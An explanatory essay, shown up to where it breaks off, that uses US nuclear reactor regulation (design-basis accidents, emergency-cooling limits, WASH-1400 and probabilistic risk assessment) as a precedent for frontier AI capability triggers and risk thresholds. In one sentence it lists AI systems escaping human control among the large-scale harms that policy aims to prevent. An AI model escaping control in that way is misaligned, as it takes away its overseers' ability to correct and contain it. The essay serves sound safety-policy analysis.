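# Deterministic and Risk-Informed Nuclear Regulation as a Precedent for AI Capability Triggers

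## Background: reactor accidents, AI models and how limits on risk are stated

Deterministic and risk-informed regulation are two approaches to deciding whether a nuclear reactor is safe enough to operate. A deterministic criterion is a pass-or-fail requirement that the plant stay within a fixed limit under a specified condition, with no calculation of how probable that condition is. Under risk-informed regulation, regulators keep such requirements and weigh them together with estimates of how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) based its reactor rules on deterministic criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it in 1975, gradually added estimates of risk.

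Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must now similarly decide whether a model is safe enough to build or release. They mostly base their rules on what a model can do and seldom quantify the likelihood of harm. On one reading, AI safety rules are at roughly the same stage as reactor rules were before 1975.

### How a reactor core melts

A reactor's core holds fuel in long, thin metal tubes. Splitting atoms heats the fuel, and in most American plants water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Splitting atoms also produces radioactive fragments, called fission products. The metal wall of the tubes, called the cladding, normally keeps these fragments out of the water.

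A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly by inserting control rods, but they cannot stop the fission products from decaying and giving off heat. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of full power immediately after shutdown and below 1 per cent within a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, that is about 200 megawatts immediately after shutdown and below 30 megawatts within a day.

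By the late 1960s, American regulators worried most about a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a large pipe breaks and the water covering the core escapes. Plants have an emergency core cooling system, with duplicate equipment, to replace the water quickly. If that system also fails, decay heat can melt the fuel, which can then melt through the pressure vessel that holds the core.

Coolant can also escape without a broken pipe. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam. Fearing that the emergency water would overfill another part of the system, they cut back its flow. The water level dropped and part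 of the core melted, though very little radioactivity left the site.

The last barrier is the containment, a gas-tight building, often domed, that surrounds the reactor and its steam equipment. The NRC's short history of nuclear regulation describes how confidence in the containment weakened. Experts believed that in older, smaller reactors it would prevent a massive release even if the core melted through its vessel. In the late 1960s, manufacturers were designing units of 800 to 1,000 megawatts of electricity, although operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Larger cores produce more decay heat, and the manufacturers had not enlarged the containments in proportion. Molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor, or react with water and cause a steam explosion.

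The AEC set up a task force on the problem in 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable, but that a loss of coolant could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, but the AEC had very little experimental evidence about how well it would work.

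### The two regulators

Congress created the AEC in 1946 and opened the way to commercial nuclear power in 1954. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the 1954 law required the AEC both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules were too lax on reactor safety, radiation and the siting of plants. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and the NRC began work on 19 January 1975, alongside a separate agency for energy research and development (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

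Neither agency started out with numbers for the chance of an accident. The AEC judged reactor designs by operating experience, engineering judgement and experiments with test reactors. It required backup equipment, and it assumed the worst probable conditions when it examined how an accident might disable a safety system. Its officials described likelihood in words. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, told a congressional committee in 1967 that nobody really expected an accident in which radioactive material escaped, but that nobody could be fully certain it would not happen. His description could have fit a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million.

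### Three questions about risk

The vocabulary that the NRC now uses for this gap came later, from two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How probable is each of those failures?
3. How much damage would each one do?

Each answer to the first question is a scenario, for example "a main pipe breaks and emergency cooling fails". Call it *s*. It has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, which might be a number of deaths or a dose of radiation. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

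*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it discards information. A one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single death both come to 0.01 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. They preferred a curve that shows how the chance of harm falls as the harm gets worse. To draw it, an analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad.

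Critics of WASH-1400, the 1975 study that first put systematic probabilities on American reactor accidents, objected that a list of scenarios is never complete and that the danger lay in whatever its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick later accepted the point and suggested adding a line for "other" to the table of scenarios, with its own probability. Some evidence bears on that probability, if only the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. They added that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted scenarios too, so the objection alone cannot settle the choice. This is a fair reply to someone who would reject all risk analysis, but it is less useful to a regulator who needs the total risk, since the probability for "other" may rest on very little evidence.

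They also distinguished probability from frequency. A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials, such as how often a type of valve sticks. A *probability* is a numerical measure of a state of knowledge, so one can state it even for an event that has never occurred. They took this to answer the complaint that there is too little data to use probability. When data are scarce, they argued, probability is the only thing one can use. But this definition also means that an analyst can always produce a number, however little evidence supports it.

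The NRC adopted Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Its *Risk Assessment in Regulation* states that the agency traditionally asked what can go wrong and what the consequences are, and that it now also asks the second of the three questions, how likely something is to go wrong. For Kaplan and Garrick, a list of scenarios and consequences without probabilities describes a *hazard*, a source of danger, whereas a risk includes the chance that the danger turns into harm. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowing boat and small in a liner.

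Early regulators did consider likelihood. The white paper attached to Vietti-Cook's *Staff Requirements* (1999), in which the NRC's commissioners defined their terms, describes "implied, but unquantified, elements of probability" in the older approach. Regulators considered probability when they chose the design-basis accidents, the fixed list of accidents that a plant's safety systems had to withstand. Leaving an event off the list meant judging it too unlikely to matter. Once the list was set, nobody had to estimate how often the accidents on it would occur.

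### Frontier AI models and what evaluations measure

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers that developers adjust, in a process called training, until the models perform well on huge amounts of text and other data. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts a model as "frontier" if it can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models. The models that qualify change as the field advances, and newer ones have since overtaken the paper's examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

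Many of a model's abilities can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help a terrorist develop a toxin. Koessler and colleagues focus on large-scale harms, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. They argue that much of this risk could come from a few company decisions, chiefly whether to begin a large training run and whether to release the finished model.

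Before such a decision, a developer can run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. Evaluators give it tasks in an area of concern, such as breaking into a computer system, and record how well it performs. Some evaluations also examine how people use the model, but most measure the model alone. The amount of harm also depends on how many malicious people would use the model, how capable and determined they are, and how well society has prepared. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

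Developers tie safeguards to these tests in advance. They name an ability that would make a model dangerous and specify the protection such a model would need. A model can go ahead under its existing protections if testing shows that it lacks the ability. If it has the ability, or is close to it, the developer must first put the specified safeguards in place, and may have to pause until they are ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind by mid-2024.

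### Thresholds for risk, capability and compute

A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for when someone may take a risk. The most direct kind is a **risk threshold**, a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. To apply this rule, an engineer has to estimate how probable the failure is. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an equivalent for AI might prohibit a system from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing *X* amount of economic damage by more than *Y* percentage points, but they do not specify *X* or *Y*. When they wrote, companies did not appear to have clear limits of this sort.

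A **capability trigger**, which developers usually call a capability threshold, is a stated ability that calls for stated safeguards once an AI model reaches it. An example would be the ability to give a user instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A capability trigger is also a risk acceptance criterion, because it sets the conditions on which a developer may proceed, but the developer can apply it without estimating the chance of an attack.

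A **compute threshold** is an amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). Its provider then has further duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Models have tended to become more capable as developers used more computation on them, and a developer can forecast the amount early. But computation is a poor guide to harm, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They do not count it as a risk acceptance criterion because they think it should not decide whether a model may go ahead.

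The closer a measure is to actual harm, the harder it is to obtain. Anyone with the training records can count operations, but testing a model's abilities takes more work. Estimating the resulting harm is harder still, and Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that such estimates were highly unreliable. They nevertheless saw drawbacks to setting capability triggers without them. Companies that set these triggers seemed to ask mostly whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. Such a trigger may be too strict if the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it. Triggers for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, may also unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk.

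In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, these companies were asking what can go wrong and what the consequences are, which is how the NRC describes its own traditional approach. The similarity is real but may be shallow. Two rules that both lack a probability can still differ in what they test, what they require afterwards, and how much the rule-makers know about the ways things go wrong. Adding a probability would not necessarily improve a rule, since an analyst can produce one from almost any evidence. The open questions are whether capability triggers resemble the early reactor rules in other ways, and when a rule should include a probability.

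## Deterministic criteria: the design-basis accident

### The exclusion distance

American regulators first tried to protect the public from reactors by keeping people away from them. In 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguards Committee, a group of independent experts led by the physicist Edward Teller, to review reactors that two government laboratories wanted to build. The committee soon became more worried about the reactors already running at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons. It considered them the least safe that the AEC had. As Bartel recounts in *WASH-1400* (2016), a history published by the NRC, the committee proposed an exclusion distance, within which nobody should live:

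*D* = 0.01 × √*P*

*D* is the distance in miles and *P* is the reactor's power in kilowatts. The Hanford B reactor produced 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so its nearest neighbours should have been 5 miles away.

Under this formula, the excluded area grows in proportion to power. Hanford B needed a circle of about 79 square miles. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would need one of more than 900 square miles, with a radius of about 17 miles.

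The formula did not account for how well the reactor was built or how probable an accident was. The committee defended it on the grounds that, "in our present state of knowledge", it could not recommend that people settle any closer. This was reasonable in the 1940s. If nobody can say which safety features will work, it makes sense to rely on distance, which does not depend on them. But the formula gave designers no credit for a safer reactor, and one AEC veteran recalled it as very conservative and very unrealistic.

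The rule quickly became unworkable. Hanford was a large, isolated government reservation, yet the circles around its reactors extended beyond its boundaries. The government kept the reactors running because it needed the plutonium. The committee asked General Electric, which operated the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but General Electric never found any. An electricity company that wanted to build near its customers would have had even less room.

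### From distance to a list of accidents

For civilian plants, the AEC came to rely more on design. A designer had to identify the worst accidents that could credibly happen, which the AEC called maximum credible accidents, and show that the plant's safety features would protect the public from them. Regulators later renamed them design-basis accidents, and the list grew to more than a dozen.

The NRC's list of design-basis accidents for conventional reactors includes a major break in the reactor's cooling system, the violent ejection of a control rod from the core, and the stoppage of a main coolant pump. In Bartel's history, Robert Budnitz, a former head of the NRC's research office, says that a design-basis accident "is not an accident at all". He means that each item is only an initiating event, which the designer must prevent from leading to a release of radioactive material.

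The list affects equipment requirements as well as the safety analysis. Plant owners must apply stricter quality controls to "safety-related" equipment, which includes the pumps, valves and generators that have to work during a listed event. They must also show that this equipment can withstand the conditions an accident would create. Other equipment does not have to meet the same standards, even if it might be useful in a real accident.

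According to the NRC, its early rules considered engineering margins and defence in depth as well as the list. An engineering margin is the gap between the conditions a component is expected to face and those that would break it. Defence in depth is the use of several protective layers, so that no single failure leads to harm. In a reactor, the main layers are the cladding, the vessel with its pipes, and the containment. Distance from towns adds some protection.

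Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail separately. The Ergen task force's report was troubling because the containment depended on the cooling system it was supposed to back up.

### Analysing a large pipe break

The AEC adopted its limits for emergency cooling in January 1974, after contentious hearings in 1972. Critics had questioned whether the cooling systems would work at all, and tests on a small-scale model had suggested that emergency water might flow straight out through the broken pipe. The limits are in section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations and were still in force in July 2026, according to *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

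**Choosing the initiating event.** The largest break that an analyst must consider is a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe in the cooling system, in which the pipe snaps in two and water pours out of both ends. The analyst must also calculate the effects of breaks of other sizes and in other places, enough to be sure of including the most severe case. The rule does not require an estimate of how often a pipe of this kind breaks.

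The analyst next assumes that the plant loses outside power and that one piece of safety equipment also fails, the one whose failure would do the most damage. Engineers call the second assumption the single-failure criterion. Suppose a plant has two sets of emergency pumps, each with its own diesel generator. If one generator does not start, the other set of pumps must be able to cool the core alone. The analyst can count only on safety-related equipment, even if ordinary pumps would probably be available too. In practice, the builder has to install at least one backup for every essential safety function to meet the criterion.

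The analyst then uses a computer model to calculate how hot the fuel gets. The analyst can follow Appendix K of the regulations, which prescribes conservative assumptions, such as decay heat 20 per cent higher than the values in a 1971 draft industry standard. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, that adds roughly 40 megawatts immediately after shutdown. Alternatively, the analyst can use a realistic model, but must compare it with experiments and estimate its uncertainties.

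**Comparing the result with fixed limits.** The calculation has to meet five criteria:

- The cladding must stay at or below 2,200°F (1,204°C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The cladding must not produce more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that it would produce if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
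- The system must be able to remove decay heat for as long as the fuel needs it.

Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which turns the metal into brittle oxide and releases hydrogen and more heat. When cold emergency water reaches brittle cladding, the tubes can shatter and spill their fuel. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), regulators developed the limits on temperature and oxidation as surrogates for keeping the core in a coolable shape. They are useful because an engineer can calculate a temperature much more easily than the final shape of a damaged core.

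The result is a pass or a fail. A plant with a calculated peak of 2,190°F passes and one with a peak of 2,210°F fails, whether the pipe is likely to break once in a thousand years or once in a million. Probability matters only when an analyst uses a realistic model. The analyst must then show a "high level of probability" that the plant will stay within the limits, which NRC guidance interprets as 95 per cent. That figure assumes the pipe has broken, so it does not include the chance of the break itself.

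### Whether the 2026 proposal changes the limits

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules in response to an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025. The proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep the limits of 2,200°F and 17 per cent in section 50.46 and add an optional section, 50.46a, that treats large breaks differently.

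The new section would divide pipe breaks at a "transition break size". For breaks up to that size, operators would still have to assume the worst single failure and the loss of outside power. The NRC would class larger breaks as beyond the design basis. Operators would still have to show that they could cool the core after even the largest break, but they could use a best estimate without allowing for its uncertainty. They could also assume that outside power and some equipment that is not safety-related would be available.

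Under the optional section, the numerical limits on temperature and oxidation would move from the regulation into guidance. An applicant could then justify a different limit, perhaps for a new type of cladding, without asking for an exemption. A plant could also adopt the new fuel criteria alone and keep the traditional analysis of large breaks. The old limits would remain, but many plants could choose not to use them.

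The proposal was not yet final in the autumn. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure, on the use of data from government demonstration reactors, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

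The NRC was considering this kind of change by 2005, when its *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* proposed a voluntary alternative for analysing pipe breaks. According to a Federal Register notice, a more recent petition asked the agency to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with limits on the share of fuel rods that rupture, 1 per cent in a small break and 10 per cent in a large one. The NRC denied the petition in 2025.

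### The judgement behind "credible"

The method depends on deciding which accidents are credible. Bartel's examples are a loss of outside power, which is credible, and a meteor strike, which is possible but not credible. Few people would object to either choice, since meteor strikes on power plants are far rarer than power failures.

The cases in between were harder to judge. For example, regulators had to decide whether the largest pipe in a plant could suddenly break, and in the 1960s the industry argued that the steel was too ductile to break that way. The word "credible", like Beck's description of accidents to Congress, could apply to accidents of very different frequencies, so two experts who used it might never discover that they disagreed about how likely an accident was.

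The NRC used the term "design basis event" in its regulations to decide which equipment counted as safety-related, but it acknowledges that the general definitions neither defined the term nor gave criteria for choosing the events. In practice, applicants worked from the list in the agency's review manual. This list was effective for large reactors similar to those already running, but less so for new kinds of reactor.

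Draft guidance issued with the 2026 proposal would finally define the word numerically. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, describes the categories in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

| Estimated frequency of the initiating event | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10,000 reactor-years | Design-basis event | Traditional conservative analysis |
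| Between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic analysis that can count on some ordinary equipment |
| Less than once in a million reactor-years | Not credible | None, unless another rule requires it |

The guidance uses the upper end of the uncertainty range for each event's frequency. For example, an event with a best estimate of once in 20,000 years belongs in the design basis if it could plausibly occur as often as once in 8,000 years.

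These figures make the judgement visible, so other people can challenge it. They also require data, or at least expert estimates, that the older approach could do without. They cover only how often initiating events occur, though a frequent event can be almost harmless and a rare one very hard to stop. The NRC chose this measure because estimating the frequency of whole accident sequences would typically need a full risk assessment, which its traditional licensing rules do not require. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found the approach workable but suggested adding limits on consequences within each category.

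### Several failures with one cause

The single-failure criterion works best when equipment fails independently. If each of two pumps fails to start once in a hundred attempts, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together about once in ten thousand attempts. Bartel describes a common-cause failure in which two pumps fail because someone has maintained both incorrectly. In that case, the second pump provides almost no extra protection.

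A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that a common cause could disable several safety systems at once. On 22 March 1975, two months after the NRC began work, workers were sealing gaps where electrical cables passed through a wall. They used a candle flame to look for air leaks, and it set fire to the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Some of these cables ran close together even though they served systems meant to back each other up. The fire disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, but its operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water, and the fuel was not damaged.

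In principle, the single-failure criterion can cover an event like the Browns Ferry fire, because the NRC's general design criteria treat several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure. But analysts can apply that definition only to occurrences they have thought of, and going through a list of pumps, valves and generators one at a time is much easier than imagining that a candle will start a fire in a cable room. Browns Ferry had the duplicate equipment that the criterion required, but its designers had not separated the duplicates well enough to protect them from a fire.

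A station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, exposes the same weakness. The standard analysis assumes the loss of outside power and only one other failure. A blackout also involves the failure of all the emergency generators, so it fell outside the original design basis. The NRC did not adopt a specific rule on it until 1988. The agency also wrote a separate rule for events in which the reactor fails to shut down when it should. Regulators could extend the list as they learned more, but only after someone recognised a gap.

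### Large breaks and small ones

A design-basis analysis focuses on the case with the worst calculated result. For emergency cooling, this was usually the largest pipe break, which therefore determined much of the system's design. The effect is large enough that, in the 2026 proposal, the NRC expects that relaxing the analysis of large breaks alone would allow "a wide range of changes" at existing plants.

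A less severe accident can contribute more to risk than the worst case. Small leaks may happen more often than large ones, and they can be harder to manage. After a large break, the pressure falls quickly and high-volume pumps can refill the reactor. After a small one, the pressure can stay too high for those pumps to work, and operators may misunderstand what is happening for hours. WASH-1400 later found that small breaks contributed much more to risk than engineers had thought, and large breaks less. The Three Mile Island accident was in effect a small break, because water escaped through a valve that had stuck open.

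The rule required analysts to calculate a range of break sizes, including small ones, but it ranked them by temperature regardless of how likely they were. If a rare break reaches 2,150°F and a common one reaches 1,500°F, the rare break sets the design, and the calculation gives no reason to put more effort into the common one. The calculation also reveals little about operator mistakes, such as cutting back the emergency water at Three Mile Island.

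### Why the method was useful

Despite these faults, the method was well suited to an industry with little experience. Early attempts to calculate accident probabilities had failed, but a regulator could still require a plant to survive a broken pipe. Showing that a plant met this requirement took physics, experiments and a computer model, but no record of how often large pipes break.

The answer was also fairly easy to check, because another engineer could repeat the calculation, question an input and see whether the result still fell below 2,200°F. Under the current rule, a plant owner who finds an error or makes a change that shifts the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F must report it to the NRC within 30 days. If the corrected result exceeds a limit, the owner must propose immediate steps to fix the problem. These checks can show that a plant meets the rule, but not that the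 rule covers the right accidents.

Conservative margins also gave some protection against accidents that nobody had analysed. At Three Mile Island the containment held, although its designers had sized it for the steam from a large pipe break, not for the sequence that occurred. At Browns Ferry the operators used pumps that a design-basis analysis would have left out because they were not part of the emergency system. Equipment for one severe accident is often useful in another, and plants usually have more resources than the analysis assumes.

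Nobody knows how much safety a margin adds until someone studies the risk. Pessimistic assumptions may be excessive in one part of the plant while another part has a serious weakness. When Nieh announced the 2026 proposal, he said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism", Power Magazine reported. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards generally supported the proposal but warned that removing detailed requirements could accidentally create new vulnerabilities. Both concerns are legitimate, but regulators cannot tell from a list of passed tests which one applies to a particular requirement.

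Margins can also stop working when the technology changes. The emergency-cooling rule allows some cladding to swell and burst, provided the core stays within the limits. Fuel that has spent longer in a reactor can break into fragments, which may escape through the burst. American companies now want to use their fuel for longer, but the NRC says its current regulations do not explicitly address this dispersal. The cladding might therefore stay below the 2,200°F limit while some of the fuel escaped. The NRC thinks water could still cool a limited amount of dispersed fuel, but it has not yet defined how much would be acceptable.

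New reactor designs raise a similar problem for defence in depth. The draft guidance treats compliance with the NRC's traditional licensing rules as enough to ensure defence in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agrees for large water-cooled reactors, because regulators wrote the rules for these reactors and added requirements as operating experience revealed their weaknesses. The committee is less confident about reactors with unfamiliar coolants and safety systems, and suggests that their designers may need to assess defence in depth separately.

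## Probabilistic risk assessment: WASH-1400, its rejection and Three Mile Island

A design-basis analysis assumes that a pipe has broken and checks whether the plant can withstand the break. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) also estimates how often pipes break and how often the safety equipment fails. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to harm, then estimate the frequency and consequences of each. American engineers spent about twenty years trying to produce such an assessment for reactors. Their first full study, WASH-1400, came out in 1975, and the NRC disowned its main conclusion a little over three years later.

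### A leak and two pumps

Suppose a small leak drains cooling water from a reactor once in 1,000 years on average. Two emergency pumps can replace the water, and either is enough alone. Each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If both fail, the fuel overheats.

An event tree follows this accident forward in time, starting with the leak and branching wherever a piece of equipment may work or fail. The analyst finds the frequency of a path by multiplying the frequency of the leak by the probability of each branch on the path. If the pump failures are unrelated, the path to core damage has a frequency of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in ten million years.

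A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a pump is needed 1,000 times. Its motor fails to start five times, the pump is out for repair four times, and someone has left its valve shut once. Any one of these causes is enough to stop the pump from working, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate and adds their probabilities to get 1 in 100. Losing all the emergency water requires pump A *and* pump B to fail, so the analyst joins the two pumps with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. This lets an analyst estimate the failure rate of a system that has never failed, provided there are records for its parts.

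The multiplication is correct only if the pumps fail independently. Now suppose that one technician services both pumps, and on the day they forget to reopen one valve they forget the other too. A tenth of pump failures then have a shared cause, which disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands. The other failures, nine in 1,000 for each pump, still coincide only by chance:

*P*(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

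Core damage now has a frequency of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, roughly eleven times higher than before.

| Path after the leak | Frequency per year if failures are unrelated | Frequency per year if a tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both pumps fail | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making. If the pumps failed independently, a third pump would cut the risk by a factor of 100. If the technician can forget all three valves, a third pump removes only about 7 per cent of the risk, and having a second person check the valves would be better.

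A full assessment has a tree for every event that could start an accident. Adding the frequencies of all the paths to serious fuel damage gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of such accidents per reactor per year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) gives the example of 100 reactors, each with a CDF of one in 1,000, which would have one expected core-damage accident in ten years. Some assessments stop at core damage, while others also estimate how often the containment fails and how much radioactive material escapes. The most complete also estimate the effects on health and the economy.

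### Estimates too low to believe

As early as 1950, the Reactor Safeguards Committee wanted an estimate of the probability of a reactor disaster. It noted that engineers already used probabilities for other technologies, and said it would stop worrying about the Hanford reactors if somebody could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation argued that a disaster would result from a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so the company could estimate its probability by studying each link separately and combining the results.

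Within eight months General Electric realised that it could not produce realistic figures. Its engineers struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail, and its failure records did not suit the statistical method. Bartel adds that the company's statisticians did not know enough about reactors and its engineers were not trained in statistics. The company kept collecting component data, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had failed to build a working model.

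Meanwhile, the AEC had a published estimate of consequences but no reliable probability to go with it. WASH-740, a 1957 report by Brookhaven National Laboratory for Congress, estimated that an accident could, in the worst case, cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and described the probability as "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some of the experts refused to give a number because they did not want to encourage the idea that one existed.

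Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had become larger, so the consequences of an accident were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC then sought accident probabilities to put this in context and obtained two very different estimates. Planning Research Corporation, working from limited operating data, concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. For a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that limit would allow two major accidents a year. The other estimate combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At 10⁻¹⁶, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. (Bartel's history makes this comparison but misprints the figure as 10⁻⁶.) The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency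 did not publish the update.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards can easily produce figures like 10⁻¹⁶. If eight independent safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, all eight will fail together once in 10¹⁶ demands. The AEC recognised that much of the error came from common-cause failures, which this calculation leaves out.

The same problem arose in a dispute over emergency shutdown (scram). In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in 1,000 demands. The estimate allowed for causes that could disable every backup at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. General Electric put the odds of an accident without shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser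 at the AEC, called this "nonsense" and told superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

Hanauer also had broader objections to probability analysis. He thought nobody could be confident that analysts had considered every way a reactor might fail, that their models matched the failures that would occur, or that they had enough data on failure rates. General Electric's own work at Hanford had shown that the worries about overlooked failures and insufficient data were justified.

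During the shutdown dispute, the AEC's staff set an informal target of a one in a million chance per year of a major accident, and one in ten million for any single type. But they could not check whether a plant met it, because a fleet of 1,000 reactors would take 10,000 years to accumulate ten million reactor-years.

### Why the AEC tried again

Political pressure made the AEC try again before it had answered these objections. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for the AEC's claim that the worst accidents were too improbable to analyse.

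In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the work. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen warned that the results would lack precision. Hanauer replied that the team might have to learn by trying.

The AEC's leaders had a result in mind. Its general manager thought the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, an influential commissioner, did not want Rasmussen to calculate consequences until the study had convincing estimates of probability, and he added a section comparing the risks of reactors with those of cars, planes and other everyday hazards. Rasmussen won the commission's full approval in May 1973 with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious effects on health had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Wellock describes that figure as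 more judgement than method, because Rasmussen's team had done little fault-tree work by then.

All this is a reason to read WASH-1400 with suspicion. But the study put the probability of a core melt about 50 times higher than the one in a million that experts often quoted, so it did not simply repeat what its sponsors expected.

### How Rasmussen's team made its estimate

WASH-1400 is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Rasmussen directed it part-time, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day.

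The team studied two reactors, each the largest of its type that was about to start operating. Surry Unit 1, in Virginia, is a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps the water in its core under enough pressure to stay liquid and makes steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself. The team then applied its results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

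Rasmussen's team began with fault trees. These were good for estimating how often one system would fail, but awkward for accidents in which one safety system affects another, so the team added event trees to set out the sequences. For example, the Surry plant has three tanks that push emergency water into the reactor under gas pressure. The system normally fails only if two tanks fail. In some accidents, however, the broken pipe is the one that connects a tank to the reactor, so the failure of one more tank is enough. The analysts used the event tree to determine which of these cases to put in the fault tree.

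A typical fault tree in the study had about 300 basic failures joined by about 1,000 gates, and 30,000 combinations of those failures would disable the system. This detail helped the analysts find single faults that could disable several parts at once, such as a technician miscalibrating a whole group of sensors.

Nuclear plants had not been running long enough to provide all the failure rates, so the team added data from other industries. Most rates were uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, and some by more. Data on human error were especially scarce, and the team relied partly on judgement. In some circumstances it estimated a 1-in-100 chance that an operator would fail to open a manual valve, compared with a 1-in-10,000 chance that the valve would be shut because of a mechanical fault. The team also counted time lost to maintenance, because even a well-built pump is unavailable 0.6 per cent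 of the time if it is out of service for one hour a week.

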